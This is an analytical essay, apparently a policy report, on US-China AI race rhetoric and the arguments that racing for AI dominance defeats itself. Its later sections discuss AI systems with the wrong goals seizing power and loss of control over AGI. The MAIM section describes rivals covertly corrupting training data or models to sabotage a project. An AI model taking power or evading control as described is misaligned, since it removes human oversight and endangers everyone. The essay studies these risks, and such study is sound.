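The government gave two explanations for the rules. In its press release, the Bureau said China used these chips to build weapons of mass destruction, improve military decisions and commit human rights abuses. At a public briefing six days later, its officials said the controls reflected the aim of keeping as large a lead as possible, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2022). The second explanation fits the design better, because a rule covering every advanced chip factory in China affects far more than weapons. It is also more alarming for China, because a rival can sometimes satisfy a government that worries about weapons, for example by accepting inspections,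 but can satisfy one that wants the largest possible lead only by falling behind.

Allies featured more in Sullivan's speech than in the rules. He made alliances one of the four pillars of his technology strategy, called the G7 a steering committee of the free world, and listed technology initiatives with the European Union, India, Japan, South Korea and others. The Bureau reported only that it had "briefed and consulted" close allies about the controls.

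Transformer traces the policy of winning the AI race partly to the National Security Commission on AI, a panel chaired by the former Google chief Eric Schmidt. In 2021 the panel called for tighter controls on chip-making equipment and five times as much Pentagon spending on AI. Several people who prepared the 2022 export controls had overlapped at a Georgetown University research centre or in the White House science office. One of them was Tarun Chhabra, who has since testified to the Senate for Anthropic. AGI became a motive later. After ChatGPT appeared, senior officials increasingly worried that AGI might arrive soon and suddenly, and that the first country to have it would gain a lasting advantage. By January 2025, Axios reporters who had interviewed Biden's senior staff concluded that every move the administration made was meant to stop China from reaching AGI first.

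### The call for a Manhattan Project

In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission called for an open race to AGI, which it defined as systems at least as good as people in every cognitive domain. Congress set up the commission, which is known for hawkish proposals, in 2000. According to its *2024 Executive Summary* (2024), its mandate is to report on what trade and economic ties with China mean for national security. The trade publication MeriTalk reported that the commission's top recommendation that year was for Congress to establish and fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI and acquire it.

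The original Manhattan Project built the first atomic bombs, so the comparison implies that a country acquires AGI at a particular moment, and with it something close to a decisive strategic advantage. That advantage is a much more ambitious goal than the lead in chips that Sullivan had described. The commission wanted private companies as partners rather than allied governments.

The commission can only advise, and Digital Watch, in *Congressional panel pushes for AI investment to counter China*, noted that it attached no specific funding plan to its recommendation. No government AGI project on this model had appeared by May 2026, when Dubach found that the leading laboratories had still not merged into one. Private investors were paying for frontier AI instead. Washington had already put money on a comparable scale into semiconductors. Sullivan boasted in 2022 that the CHIPS Act's $52 billion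 for making chips in the United States and for research exceeded the real cost of the Manhattan Project.

The proposal still mattered, partly because of who supported it. Jacob Helberg, the commissioner who warned most prominently about China's progress towards AGI, later became Trump's Under Secretary of State for Economic Growth, Energy and Environment. Although Congress did not act on the recommendation, a foreign government could reasonably treat it as a sign of what some influential Americans wanted.

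### What the 2025 Action Plan meant by dominance

The White House's *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan* (2025) opens with a statement from Trump that calls "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" a national security imperative. Michael Kratsios, David Sacks and Marco Rubio signed the introduction, which says that the United States is in a race to achieve global dominance in AI, compares it to the space race, and says that America and its allies must win. Ford's summary for the legal website Lawfare, *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025), also describes AI dominance as the foundation of the plan's view of national security.

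The policies are more commercial than these words suggest. Kratsios, Sacks and Rubio argue that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and reap economic and military benefits. On this theory, a country wins by having the most customers. Transformer reports that Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, has said that winning means the world runs on American technology rather than China's. His colleague Sriram Krishnan called the idea of imminent AGI a distraction. An official who does not expect AGI soon has more reason to sell as much as possible now than to race towards a single decisive moment.

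On the military side, the plan calls for wider use of AI in the Defense Department, data centres that can withstand attacks by the most capable states, and more intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects. But it does not explain how these measures would lead to world dominance, and it leaves frontier development to private companies. Its language is the most sweeping of the official documents, while the commission's recommendation describes the more dangerous kind of race. Trump's remark that "whoever wins AI wins" could refer to either kind. A planner in Beijing who had only these public statements would have to guess how far "dominance" means market share.

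The White House wants allies to buy American AI and enforce American rules, according to the *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), archived by AGORA. The Commerce Department would invite groups of companies to assemble complete packages of American chips, models, software and standards, and agencies such as the Export-Import Bank would help arrange deals with countries willing to join "America's AI alliance". Members would have to meet security requirements approved by Washington. The White House also wants allies to adopt American export controls and avoid "backfilling", which means selling China what American companies may not. If they refuse, the plan proposes using secondary tariffs and the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which lets Washington control goods that foreign companies make with American technology.

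The coalition in Trump's Action Plan differs from the one Amodei described in June 2026, whose members would have to renounce AI-powered repression. The plan asks countries to buy American technology and restrict China but sets few conditions on how they use the technology at home, so a government that uses AI to watch its own citizens could join this coalition more easily than Amodei's. The plan also gives allies a reason to look for alternatives, since a country that depends on American chips is exposed to US tariffs and product rules if it later disagrees with Washington.

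In the plan's section on diplomacy, the White House says many proposals from the United Nations, the G7 and similar bodies are too burdensome or influenced by Chinese companies. It tells officials to counter authoritarian influence in these bodies but proposes no talks with China about shared dangers. This gives the foreclosure claim some support, since a government that treats international bodies mainly as places to compete is less likely to use them to cooperate.

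The administration's later conduct was less consistent. In spring 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting any other nation set the global standard. Around the same time, the Wall Street Journal reported that Washington and Beijing were considering official talks on AI, with Bessent leading the American side. Competitive rhetoric did not stop the administration from exploring talks, though it may have affected what the two sides could agree on.

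### Selling chips to a rival

The United States tightened its chip controls before loosening them. When it began to require licences for the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market, the company took a charge of several billion dollars on unsold stock, according to *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*. On 9 December 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could export the more powerful H200 to China if it paid the government a 25 per cent fee on all sales (Babic and Wong, 2026). Senator Elizabeth Warren and others accused him of selling out national security.

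Less than five months earlier, the White House's Action Plan had called denying adversaries advanced computing a matter of national security. Allowing H200 sales to China for a fee is hard to reconcile with that. If the chips would significantly help China's armed forces, a quarter of the price would be poor compensation. If they would not, the case for withholding them was always about commercial or technological advantage. Washington may instead be willing to sell China its second-best chips as long as it keeps the best, which would bring back the sliding scale that Sullivan had rejected.

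Trump's advisers justified the sale on strategic grounds. Sacks argues that it is better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for Beijing to have a stronger incentive to build its own chips. Nvidia says that America wins by sharing its technology with the world, and a trade association that represents Amazon, Meta and Microsoft has lobbied against tighter controls. Phenomenal World (2025) puts less weight on strategy, arguing that American technology companies had reached the limits of what they could earn under the controls and wanted to earn more abroad. It also argues that Biden's restrictions were at least as likely to have spurred Chinese innovation as to have contained it.

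The small number of advanced chips China makes is a strong argument for continuing to deny it American ones. In an analysis published by the Hudson Institute, a conservative American think tank, Feith cites IFP's estimate that Huawei will make between 62,000 and 160,000 advanced AI chips in 2026, counted in units equal to Nvidia's B300. The estimate for American production is 6.89 million. Huawei would make only 1 or 2 per cent as many, a lower share than Anthropic estimates. Feith adds that executives at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have publicly described the lack of chips as a major constraint. If China makes so few, its industry will need a long time to replace what Washington withholds, and each H200 sold to China relieves a real shortage. Sacks's theory is more persuasive over a decade than over the few years that Amodei and Aschenbrenner think will be decisive.

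Congress has not followed the White House on this. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, told a hearing in 2026 that the United States must maintain "a decisive lead in the AI race", according to *AI Competition with China Continues to Heat Up* from the American Enterprise Institute, another conservative think tank. He was talking about smuggling, and the Justice Department had just announced a case involving $2.5 billion worth of chips.

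American rhetoric about AI is only loosely connected to policy, which matters for whether that rhetoric provokes China. Officials who promised dominance have required licences for chips, allowed chip sales in return for a fee, and pressed allies not to sell equipment. Beijing could not have predicted the H200 decision from the Action Plan. It might therefore discount American speeches, or it might conclude that any relaxation could end as suddenly as it began.

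### The study of who promoted the race

*When the Chips Are Down* (April 2026), by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Coleman Snell, Shakeel Hashim and a fourth author, examines how the technology industry used the idea of a race with China. It looks at what companies said about China and what they were asking for at the time. The evidence is mostly public documents, including newspaper advertisements, industry white papers, testimony to Congress and companies' comments to the government on the Action Plan. Hashim edits Transformer, where the fourth author published a companion article.

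Companies' requests varied widely. In 2018, when senators questioned Mark Zuckerberg about the misuse of Facebook users' data, he warned that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. Two years earlier, he had been courting the Chinese government. The defence contractors Palantir and Scale AI wanted the Pentagon to spend more on AI, and both won contracts during this period, worth up to $10 billion for Palantir and $249 million for Scale AI. The day after Trump's inauguration, Scale AI's chief executive took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling him that America must win the AI war. In its comments on the Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and in every policy proposal, including a request to loosen copyright limits on training data.

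Companies have used the idea of an AI race with China to ask for opposite policies. Anthropic says that America will win by withholding chips from China, while Nvidia says that America will win by selling them there. Each position favours the company that holds it, since Anthropic competes with Chinese models and Nvidia earns money from Chinese customers. *AI Arms Race 2.0*, from the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argues that the race framing also wins American AI firms patronage from their own government and perhaps from others.

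Ó hÉigeartaigh, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, goes further and concludes that the story of China racing the United States to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". "Constructed" is a little strong, because American alarm began in 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030, and American officials cited that goal when they announced the 2022 controls. But the plan does not describe a sprint to superintelligence that one country wins for good. That idea came largely from American companies and officials.

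Documents like these cannot show a company's motives. An executive who sincerely fears China and one who only wants a contract would write much the same letter. The companion article acknowledges that some advocates are true believers. After publishing his essay, Aschenbrenner set up a hedge fund that now reportedly manages over $1.5 billion, invested largely in energy, chips and data centres. Those investments would make sense whether he wrote the essay to make money or believed its predictions.

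Private records, or cases where a company gave up money for its stated beliefs, would be better evidence of motive, and there are a few hints of each. In 2017, according to the New Yorker, Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that the claim was just a sales pitch. Anthropic, on the other hand, loses customers by banning companies with majority Chinese owners. These two cases don't establish the motives of a whole industry.

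The study also cannot show how far companies caused the policy. Kratsios, who signed the Action Plan's introduction, was once a managing director at Scale AI, but Trump may have chosen him because they already agreed. Politicians also use this language without prompting from companies. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), an analysis of congressional hearings on AI in 2023 and 2024, identifies a theme of "AI nationalism", the belief that American companies do necessary work that promotes the country's culture, values and interests. Altman appealed to this belief, but so did senators such as Chris Coons, a Democrat, who asked how to promote AI that strengthens open societies and democracy.

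Transformer's main funder, formerly called Open Philanthropy, also supported two of the research organisations that the article says shaped Biden's chip policy. This connection matters less than it might because the article discloses it and criticises a policy that those organisations helped to produce.

### The race as an argument against regulation

Companies have also used the race to argue against AI regulation at home. In 2024 California considered SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers to test powerful models for safety before releasing them. A website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned Californians that the bill would let China take the lead. In 2025 a group that Meta funds ran advertisements with a similar message, and the group's chief executive has said that a patchwork of state laws would give China a chance to surge ahead. That May the House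 of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI. Supporters said the United States would otherwise lose the race, but the moratorium did not become law. The White House took a milder approach in the Action Plan, telling agencies that fund AI to consider whether a state's rules might make the funding less effective.

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) calls this reasoning the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win. Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, thinks this belief has spread well beyond the United States, because each country can cite the others' haste as a reason for its own. If he is right, race rhetoric can make AI more dangerous even if China never spends more on it, since American politicians who hear the rhetoric may relax American rules.

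Abiri argues that the sacrifice makes sense only if three assumptions are true. The first is that a lead won by moving fast will last. He replies that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9 per cent to 2 per cent in 13 months. The second is that regulation slows innovation substantially. He answers that clear rules reduce uncertainty, that companies with good governance report smoother development, and that environmental standards helped to create Tesla and BYD rather than destroying the car industry. The third is that going faster makes the country safer overall. Abiri thinks it makes the country less safe, because fewer rules make cyberattacks and mass disinformation easier in the near term, later let more people get help with biological weapons, and in the long run push countries to deploy AGI they cannot control.

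His third reply is the most convincing, because it does not depend on what China does. If a model helps a terrorist make a pathogen, it does not matter much whether the model was ahead of its Chinese competitors. The first two replies are weaker. The gap is small in percentage terms but is still a matter of months, and safety rules for AI might be more like drug approval, which can take years, than like exhaust standards.

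People who think the Chinese threat is real can reasonably answer that a California law binds American companies but not Chinese ones. After DeepSeek released its R1 model on the day Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI, Sacks said the order had held American companies back without regard to whether China would do the same. Vice President Vance warned in Paris that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off, and that authoritarian governments had used AI for surveillance, propaganda and military power. Feith's figures on chips are also a reply to Abiri's first point. The models may be close, but the American advantage in computing is enormous, and Feith argues that it will last if policy protects it.

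This answer supports chip controls better than it supports deregulation. The advantage Feith describes comes from factories and export rules, and a safety test in California would not reduce it. People who believe in the threat can also support regulation, as Amodei does. He considers China a grave danger and wants outside evaluators inside every frontier laboratory. Even the White House made an exception in the Action Plan, where it proposed requiring federally funded research institutions to use synthetic DNA suppliers that screen their orders and customers, with the government enforcing this rather than relying on promises.

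The two sides disagree most about how much a few months matter. If AI spreads through the economy as electricity did, a three-month delay for testing would do almost no harm, and giving up safety rules to avoid it would be a mistake. If one country's systems start improving themselves and leave everyone else behind within a short period, three months might decide the outcome, though testing might also matter most in those months. The first case fits the views of officials who doubt that AGI is near, as Krishnan does, so they have little reason to fear a short delay. The delay would also shrink the lead less than the lobbyists suggest if ChinaTalk is right that Chinese laboratories slow down when American releases do.

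## Arguments that racing for dominance defeats itself, and the replies

In 2018, seven years before the White House announced a race to global dominance, Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* distinguished the dangers of race rhetoric from those of an actual race. Either can do harm without the other. Talk of a race with China can weaken American safety rules even if China does nothing differently, and two governents that never mentioned a race could still rush unsafe systems into service.

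Most later critics argue that a country that bids for a decisive AI lead damages its own security, whether it wins or loses. If they are right, the United States should not race. To conclude that speeches about the race are also dangerous, the critics would have to show that speeches help to start it or make it worse.

### If nobody can control what the winner builds

Max Tegmark's essay against Amodei's entente, whose full title begins *The Hopium Wars*, depends on the difference between an arms race and what he calls a suicide race. The winner of an arms race ends up better off than the loser. In a suicide race, both sides lose massively as soon as either one finishes. Tegmark gets there in four steps:

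1. If democracies scale up fast in order to win, China will almost certainly do the same.
2. Both sides will then cut corners on safety.
3. AGI will probably arrive before anyone knows how to control it or give it goals that suit people.
4. An AGI that nobody controls would take power from every government, including that of the country that built it.

The argument depends mostly on the claim that AGI will come before the means to control it. Tegmark points out that predicted dates for AGI had kept moving closer, while control had proved harder than many researchers expected. He adds that engineers built aeroplanes long before mechanical birds, and could likewise build a thinking machine without understanding the brain. He also thinks that companies' safety training mostly teaches a model not to say harmful things, which may leave its goals unchanged.

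Tegmark challenged anyone who disagreed to publish a plan for controlling AGI. He said he would assume that any company claiming to have a secret plan was lying, because even a company that lost the race would want the winner to be able to control its system. But a company could have a commercial reason to hide a good control method, since methods that make a model follow instructions also make it a better product.

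Expert opinion supports a weaker version of Tegmark's claim. Rendall and colleagues report that 40 per cent of the AI researchers in the 2023 survey saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. They also quote a review by Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be extremely confident either that such AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none. This evidence is a good reason for caution, but Tegmark needs something closer to certainty to show that both sides would lose.

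Advocates of a lead reply that China will build AGI whatever the United States does. The strength of this reply depends on the odds of losing control. Suppose a careful American developer has a 10 per cent chance of losing control and a careless Chinese one has a 30 per cent chance. If China is certain to build AGI, an American victory reduces the risk by 20 percentage points and also prevents Chinese domination. If nobody can control AGI, as Tegmark assumes, finishing first gains nothing and the reply fails. It succeeds against the weaker version of his premise that the experts support, but only if hurrying does not make the American developer careless too. If haste raised the American risk to 30 per cent, the only reason left to hurry would be fear of Chinese domination. Amodei accepted part of this argument when he turned to pacing.

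One reader of Tegmark's essay commented that the two sides disagree mainly about which disaster is more likely. The reader put Amodei's estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5 to 25 per cent, and guessed that he would put the chance of near-permanent authoritarianism, if nobody acts to prevent it, at 50 to 75 per cent. Someone with roughly those beliefs would want a lead and someone with the reverse beliefs would not, and neither would be making a logical error.

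Tegmark's alternative is "tool AI", meaning AI that people can control and that helps them with specific goals. Each country would set safety standards for AI out of self-interest, as it does for drugs and aircraft, and developers could not release AGI until they had proved quantitatively that it was safe. He notes that regulators already require the failure rate of jet engines to be below 0.0001 per cent per hour. This is a better answer to "China will race anyway" than a treaty would be, because a government that believed it could not control AGI would have reason to ban it at home even if it trusted no other country. But Chinese leaders would have to share Tegmark's pessimism. If they put the risk of losing control at 10 per cent, they might decide that building AGI was in their interest. It is also harder to say what counts as a tool now that companies sell programming models that help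 to build their own successors.

### When the reasons for racing are reasons to hold back

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept two assumptions behind the case for racing and argue that they count against it. One is that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. Without that advantage, no state would need to be first. The other is that governments are rational, care most about survival and understand what superintelligence could do. If they did not understand the stakes, they would not be racing.

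The advantage would be decisive only if it arrived too quickly for rivals to catch up or interfere, and if it cancelled their nuclear deterrent. A nuclear-armed government that understood this would see an American superintelligence project as a threat to its existence. It might attack the data centres and chip factories before the project was complete, judging that a cyberattack or a limited conventional strike would not lead to all-out war.

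Katzke and Futerman see only three ways in which the United States could race without a significant risk of war:

- China does not realise what superintelligence would mean. But then China is not racing, and Washington has no reason to race either.
- Washington hides how far it has got. But a project this large would show up in electricity use, construction, supply chains and the activity of researchers, and even the original Manhattan Project leaked to the Soviet Union.
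- China thinks it has a good chance of winning. But then the race is so close that the leader has no time to spare for safety.

This is the best argument against Aschenbrenner's plan in particular. A lead big enough for his six-month safety stop would give Beijing its strongest reason to attack, and a lead small enough to keep Beijing calm would be too short for the stop. Protecting American models from spies creates a similar dilemma. If China can steal the models, American spending helps it keep up, but if it can't, using force becomes more attractive.

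Katzke and Futerman argue that the same speed also makes loss of control more likely. A system that can overwhelm every army on earth, and every other AI, has probably improved very fast, and methods that controlled a weaker system may fail on a much stronger one. They take no position on how likely loss of control is, but argue that anyone who expects superintelligence to overwhelm the world's armies must also expect little time to learn how to control it. Aschenbrenner could reply that the six-month stop is meant to provide that time, which is reasonable if the lead exists and the rival waits.

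They also concede that a rational government might build superintelligence despite the danger. In their example, Washington thinks it has a 90 per cent chance of controlling the system and a 10 per cent chance of disaster. If it holds back, it sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build superintelligence, which it considers equally bad whether or not China controls the system. Washington therefore sees building as the smaller risk.

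This example would no longer support the advocates if inspections, or a Chinese law against building superintelligence, brought the 20 per cent figure below 10 per cent, because holding back would then be safer. If Washington made Beijing more afraid of an American project, the figure could rise, giving Washington a stronger reason to build. Rhetoric could therefore matter even if both governments were perfectly rational.

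Katzke and Futerman describe the resulting situation as a trust dilemma, or assurance game. In their illustration, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their printed payoffs produce this game only if the second player's number comes first in each pair. On the usual reading, with the first player's number first, holding back would be best whatever the rival did.) If q is the probability that the rival holds back, a country can expect 10q from holding back and 2q + (1 − q), or 1 + q, from racing. Holding back is better when q is greater than one ninth, so in this example a chance of Chinese restraint just over 11 per cent would be enough.

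That result comes mostly from valuing mutual restraint at 10. If it were worth 3, holding back would make sense only if the rival were more likely than not to do the same. The authors justify a high value by the dangers of a race, and they infer that even inspections that are far from perfect could make cooperation worthwhile. They also think a superintelligence project would be unusually easy to detect, because large data centres are visible from space.

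Katzke and Futerman have to explain why governments do not sign more arms treaties. They draw on Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that inspectors must see enough to confirm that a state is keeping its word, but not so much that they learn how to defeat it. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe add that this is easiest when a technology's military form looks different from its civilian form and the wider economy does not depend on it. Katzke and Futerman admit that AI in general meets neither condition, but they think a superintelligence project would meet both, because nobody yet depends on superintelligence and its training could take place away from the computers that run military AI.

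This is the weakest part of Katzke and Futerman's case in 2026. The companies closest to superintelligence sell programming models to the whole economy and use the same models to develop the next ones, so an inspector would have trouble telling a forbidden project from an ordinary product. Katzke and Futerman recognise that better algorithms or training spread over many sites could also make a project harder to detect.

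### What a country gains by racing alone

Aschenbrenner, in arguing against a treaty, assumes that a country would gain by cheating, whereas in an assurance game neither country wants to cheat if the other is keeping its word. So the two sides of the debate disagree about what a country would gain by racing while its rival held back.

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) work through this disagreement by starting with the game as advocates of racing see it, a prisoner's dilemma in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. They then change one payoff at a time.

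| Stage of the argument | Neither races | A country races alone | Both race | Only the rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The advocates' view | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| A race is more dangerous than advocates think | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| A decisive advantage is also doubtful | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Cooperation brings extra benefits | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

In this argument, the value of a race falls from 2 to 1 because of five dangers. AI systems with the wrong goals could seize power, a person or group could use obedient systems to seize it, and a frightened rival could start a preventive war. Rapid AI progress could cause repeated shocks until institutions collapsed. Competition could also push people to hand decisions to AI little by little until they no longer governed themselves. Better technical methods for keeping AI obedient would remove only the danger from systems with the wrong goals. Governments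 would have to deal with most of the others through laws, diplomacy and changes in institutions, which nobody can speed up at will.

Advocates of racing reply that safety research also needs speed, because researchers learn most from the strongest models and can use them as assistants. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that if AI develops twice as fast, each generation of models is at the frontier for half as long, so researchers have half the time to use it before something more dangerous replaces it. They add that tests for dangerous behaviour lose much of their value if the developer will not stop after a bad result. These are good arguments against racing, but not against building strong models. Researchers need capable models and time to work with them, which is close to what Amodei now wants pacing to provide.

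The paper reduces the gain from racing alone from 4 to 3 because any one step in AI capability is unlikely to be decisive. A country might need to be fifteen steps ahead, and spies make such a lead hard to keep. On a widely used five-level security scale, a company needs level five to stop a determined attack by a major state, and the paper puts the leading AI companies of 2025 at level two or three.

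These two changes are in some tension. If a decisive advantage is unlikely, rivals have less to fear from an American lead, and preventive war becomes less likely. Governments might still go to war over an advantage they wrongly believed in, but then part of the danger depends on what they are told about AI, including by both advocates and critics of a race.

Even after both changes, racing gives the same payoff as holding back if the rival holds back, and a better one if the rival races. The game becomes an assurance game only when the value of mutual restraint is raised from 3 to 5 to reflect the benefits of cooperation, such as joint safety research, common rules for testing and less risk of military escalation. Two governments that both held back without making agreements would get few of these benefits.

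The foreclosure claim therefore matters more to this argument than the acceleration claim. If a bid for dominance made agreements impossible, mutual restraint would stay at 3, and a cautious government would have little reason to choose it. The likelihood of such cooperation is outside the paper's stated scope, so the paper gives little support for its most important number.

With the final payoffs, holding back is better if the rival is more than one third likely to do the same. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that only the order of the numbers matters, but on these figures advocates of racing would have to show that China is more than two thirds likely to race, not that it is certain to. The two take no position on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race, because they do not think any country is. They argue that American restraint would make a Chinese race less likely,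 while an American race could convince Beijing that restraint is hopeless. Advocates therefore cannot simply assume that China will race anyway, though evidence about Chinese policy could still show that it will. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, including Dung, have since used a mathematical model to examine how self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium.

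### Whether a rival would sabotage the leader

A race defeats itself most dramatically when it provokes preventive action. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) builds its strategy on such action, although Schmidt and Wang (then head of Scale AI) had both promoted competition with China.

*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that a rival would have reason to stop an American bid for superintelligence. If the Americans lost control of the system, everyone would be in danger, and if they kept control, they could dominate everyone else. Chinese leaders would therefore try to disable the project before it succeeded, and Americans would do the same to a Chinese one. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and argues that it already describes the relationship between the AI powers.

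A rival could escalate gradually. It could first spy on the project to learn how it worked, then use insiders or hackers to secretly corrupt the training data or the model, so that the finished system performed poorly and nobody knew why. If this failed, the rival could openly attack the cooling systems or nearby power plants, and then fire missiles at the data centres, though the authors think missiles would probably be unnecessary. They consider large data centres almost impossible to protect. Building underground would take three to five times as long, push the total cost to several hundred billion dollars and still leave the project open to hackers and disloyal staff.

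Hendrycks and colleagues use this to argue against a Manhattan Project for superintelligence. They imagine a compound in the American desert that satellites can see, whose stated goal is a monopoly on power and whose essential researchers include many Chinese nationals. They do not believe Beijing would wait for it to succeed. They also reject a voluntary moratorium, because no one could verify it and because armed forces want the hacking and autonomous capabilities it would forbid. They agree with Katzke and Futerman about the race but propose a different remedy, in which each side openly threatens sabotage, builds data centres far from cities, and keeps competing in chips and drones.

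Whether a rival sabotaged an American AI project would depend on how great a threat it saw. Suppose Chinese leaders saw a 30 per cent chance that the project would leave China at Washington's mercy, and thought sabotage would halve that chance but carry a 10 per cent risk of nuclear war. If they considered the two outcomes equally bad, they would attack, because sabotage would cut the first risk by 15 percentage points and add only 10 points of the second. If they gave the project only a 10 per cent chance of success, sabotage would cut the first risk by just five points, so they would leave it alone. Equally effective covert hacking with a 2 per cent risk of war would still be worth it, which is why hidden sabotage is much more plausible than a missile strike.

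Some critics think sabotage would not work. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that damaging a data centre does not stop researchers elsewhere from improving algorithms and chips, so sabotage would delay superintelligence but not prevent it. They also note that cyberattacks have seldom done severe, targeted damage, even in wars between skilled opponents. If AI made the leading projects hard to hack, missiles would be the only threat left, and a mistaken belief about what was happening in one building could lead to nuclear war. Past cyberattacks may be a poor guide now that models such as Mythos Preview exist, but such models also help defenders.

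Rendall and colleagues doubt that anyone would try, because they expect leaders to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they have experience of it. They find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear power over apparently harmless activity, and cite a working paper on preventive attack by Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash of the American research organisation RAND. They make an exception for a visible intelligence explosion, in which one side's AI is clearly improving itself very fast. A government might then accept a risk of nuclear war, as the United States did during the Cuban missile crisis. An AI race could also make a war over Taiwan more likely, because Taiwan makes much of the world's supply of advanced chips.

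These objections defeat the claim that any bid for a monopoly is sure to provoke a disabling attack, because MAIM requires leaders who take superintelligence seriously, know how close their rivals are to building it and have weapons that work without starting a larger war. The objections do less to weaken the claim that a bid for dominance makes theft and covert sabotage more likely. Hendrycks and colleagues write that a project can expect to be disabled if any rival "believes it poses an unacceptable risk", so the rival's belief matters even if it is mistaken.

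Public statements could make a real difference to the risk of sabotage. A data centre used to answer customers' questions and write software looks harmless, but it looks like a military target if its owners or their government say it will produce a system able to disarm China. Aschenbrenner proposed preventing sabotage through tighter security and an offer to China, and such an announcement also makes that harder.

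### Whether a lead is needed for leverage

Advocates also argue that a country without a lead has no bargaining power, so restraint would get it nothing. Rendall and colleagues reply that Aschenbrenner's lead would produce the safety regime he promises only if several assumptions hold. The United States would have to reach superintelligence without a preventive war, then either frighten Beijing into accepting its rules or disarm and overthrow the Chinese government without unacceptable harm. Washington would also have to care enough about safety to use its power this way.

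They doubt the last assumption most, because they think the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would do what people intend. They cite a Vox article on the efficiency drive of early 2025, in which the government tried to dismiss all probationary federal employees, including most of those who worked on AI. Public statements and staffing decisions are imperfect evidence of what a government would do in an emergency, but they are better evidence than Aschenbrenner gives for the opposite view.

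The need for leverage justifies protecting some of the present American advantage, but it does not show that Washington must pursue dominance before it can negotiate. A country does need to be far ahead to make a rival accept one-sided rules, but to get both sides to accept the same limits, it needs something to give up and a way to punish cheating. The United States already has both in its compute and its control over much of the chip supply. It could offer to limit its own training runs or threaten tighter controls without first gaining another year or two of lead.

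Some cooperation does not require leverage. Rendall and colleagues recommend sharing methods for keeping AI under control, because no country benefits if a rival loses control of its systems. They cite permissive action links, devices that make it harder to use a nuclear weapon without authorisation, which the United States told the Soviet Union about during the Cold War. American researchers could publish their methods without waiting for a treaty. The precedent is imperfect because a method for making AI obedient could also make it a better instrument of repression, whereas a device that stops a rogue officer from firing a missile does not make the missile more destructive. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum recognise this trade-off when they say that learning how unlikely an AI takeover is could raise the probability of deliberate misuse.

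A bargain between Washington and Beijing would also leave out other developers. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Few of these projects could have competed with the leading American and Chinese companies, but better algorithms may eventually let developers build superintelligence on ordinary hardware. A lead would not solve this problem either, unless the leader was willing to police the other developers.

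### Whether the winner would abuse its power

Advocates want democracies to win because they fear permanent dictatorship. Katzke and Futerman answer that an American victory could end American democracy. An advantage over every foreign army would also be an advantage over Congress, the courts and the rest of the country, and it would make a coup much easier for whoever controlled the system. That might be one company, the head of a government project or part of the national security establishment.

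Katzke and Futerman add that a race makes this worse, because the project would have to be quick and secret. A system that protected democracy would need to refuse unlawful orders, as a good soldier should, and somebody would have to decide which orders are unlawful. That is partly a question for lawyers, philosophers and voters, whom a secret crash programme would leave out. Katzke and Futerman suspect that nobody could effectively limit such power, in which case the best outcome would be a benevolent despot.

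Advocates can reply that either winner would be imperfect, but that a country with elections, independent courts and a free press is less likely to produce a dictator than a one-party state. This argument works as a comparison, because even if both countries might abuse superintelligence, it is reasonable to prefer the one less likely to do so. Someone who fully accepts Katzke and Futerman's warning could still fear a Chinese victory more.

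The greater safety of a democratic winner does not justify hurrying, because the legislators, judges and journalists who make it safer work slowly and in public. The more a government sidelines them to go faster, the less it matters which country wins. The advocates' argument also depends on the character of whoever is in office. A New York Times article from September 2026, cited by Rendall and colleagues, reported Trump's view that a smart president was all that was needed to rein in AI. That is close to the reliance on one person's wisdom that the American constitution was meant to avoid.

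Amodei's proposals to prevent governments from abusing AI at home could be right, but they would do little to calm a rival. An American court that could switch off autonomous weapons would protect Americans from their own government, while officials in Beijing would still face a coalition seeking military superiority over them.

### Whether the arguments themselves alert Beijing

The American commentator Richard Hanania asked whether publishing Aschenbrenner's essay would itself alert Beijing. Anyone in China could read its appeal to Washington. If Chinese leaders had not yet understood the stakes, Aschenbrenner risked creating the rival that his plan was designed to beat.

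Katzke and Futerman's argument makes the risk of publicity more serious. The United States could race without fear of attack only if China were unaware, but then it would have no need to race. Publicity could alert China, creating both the risk of attack and the need to race.

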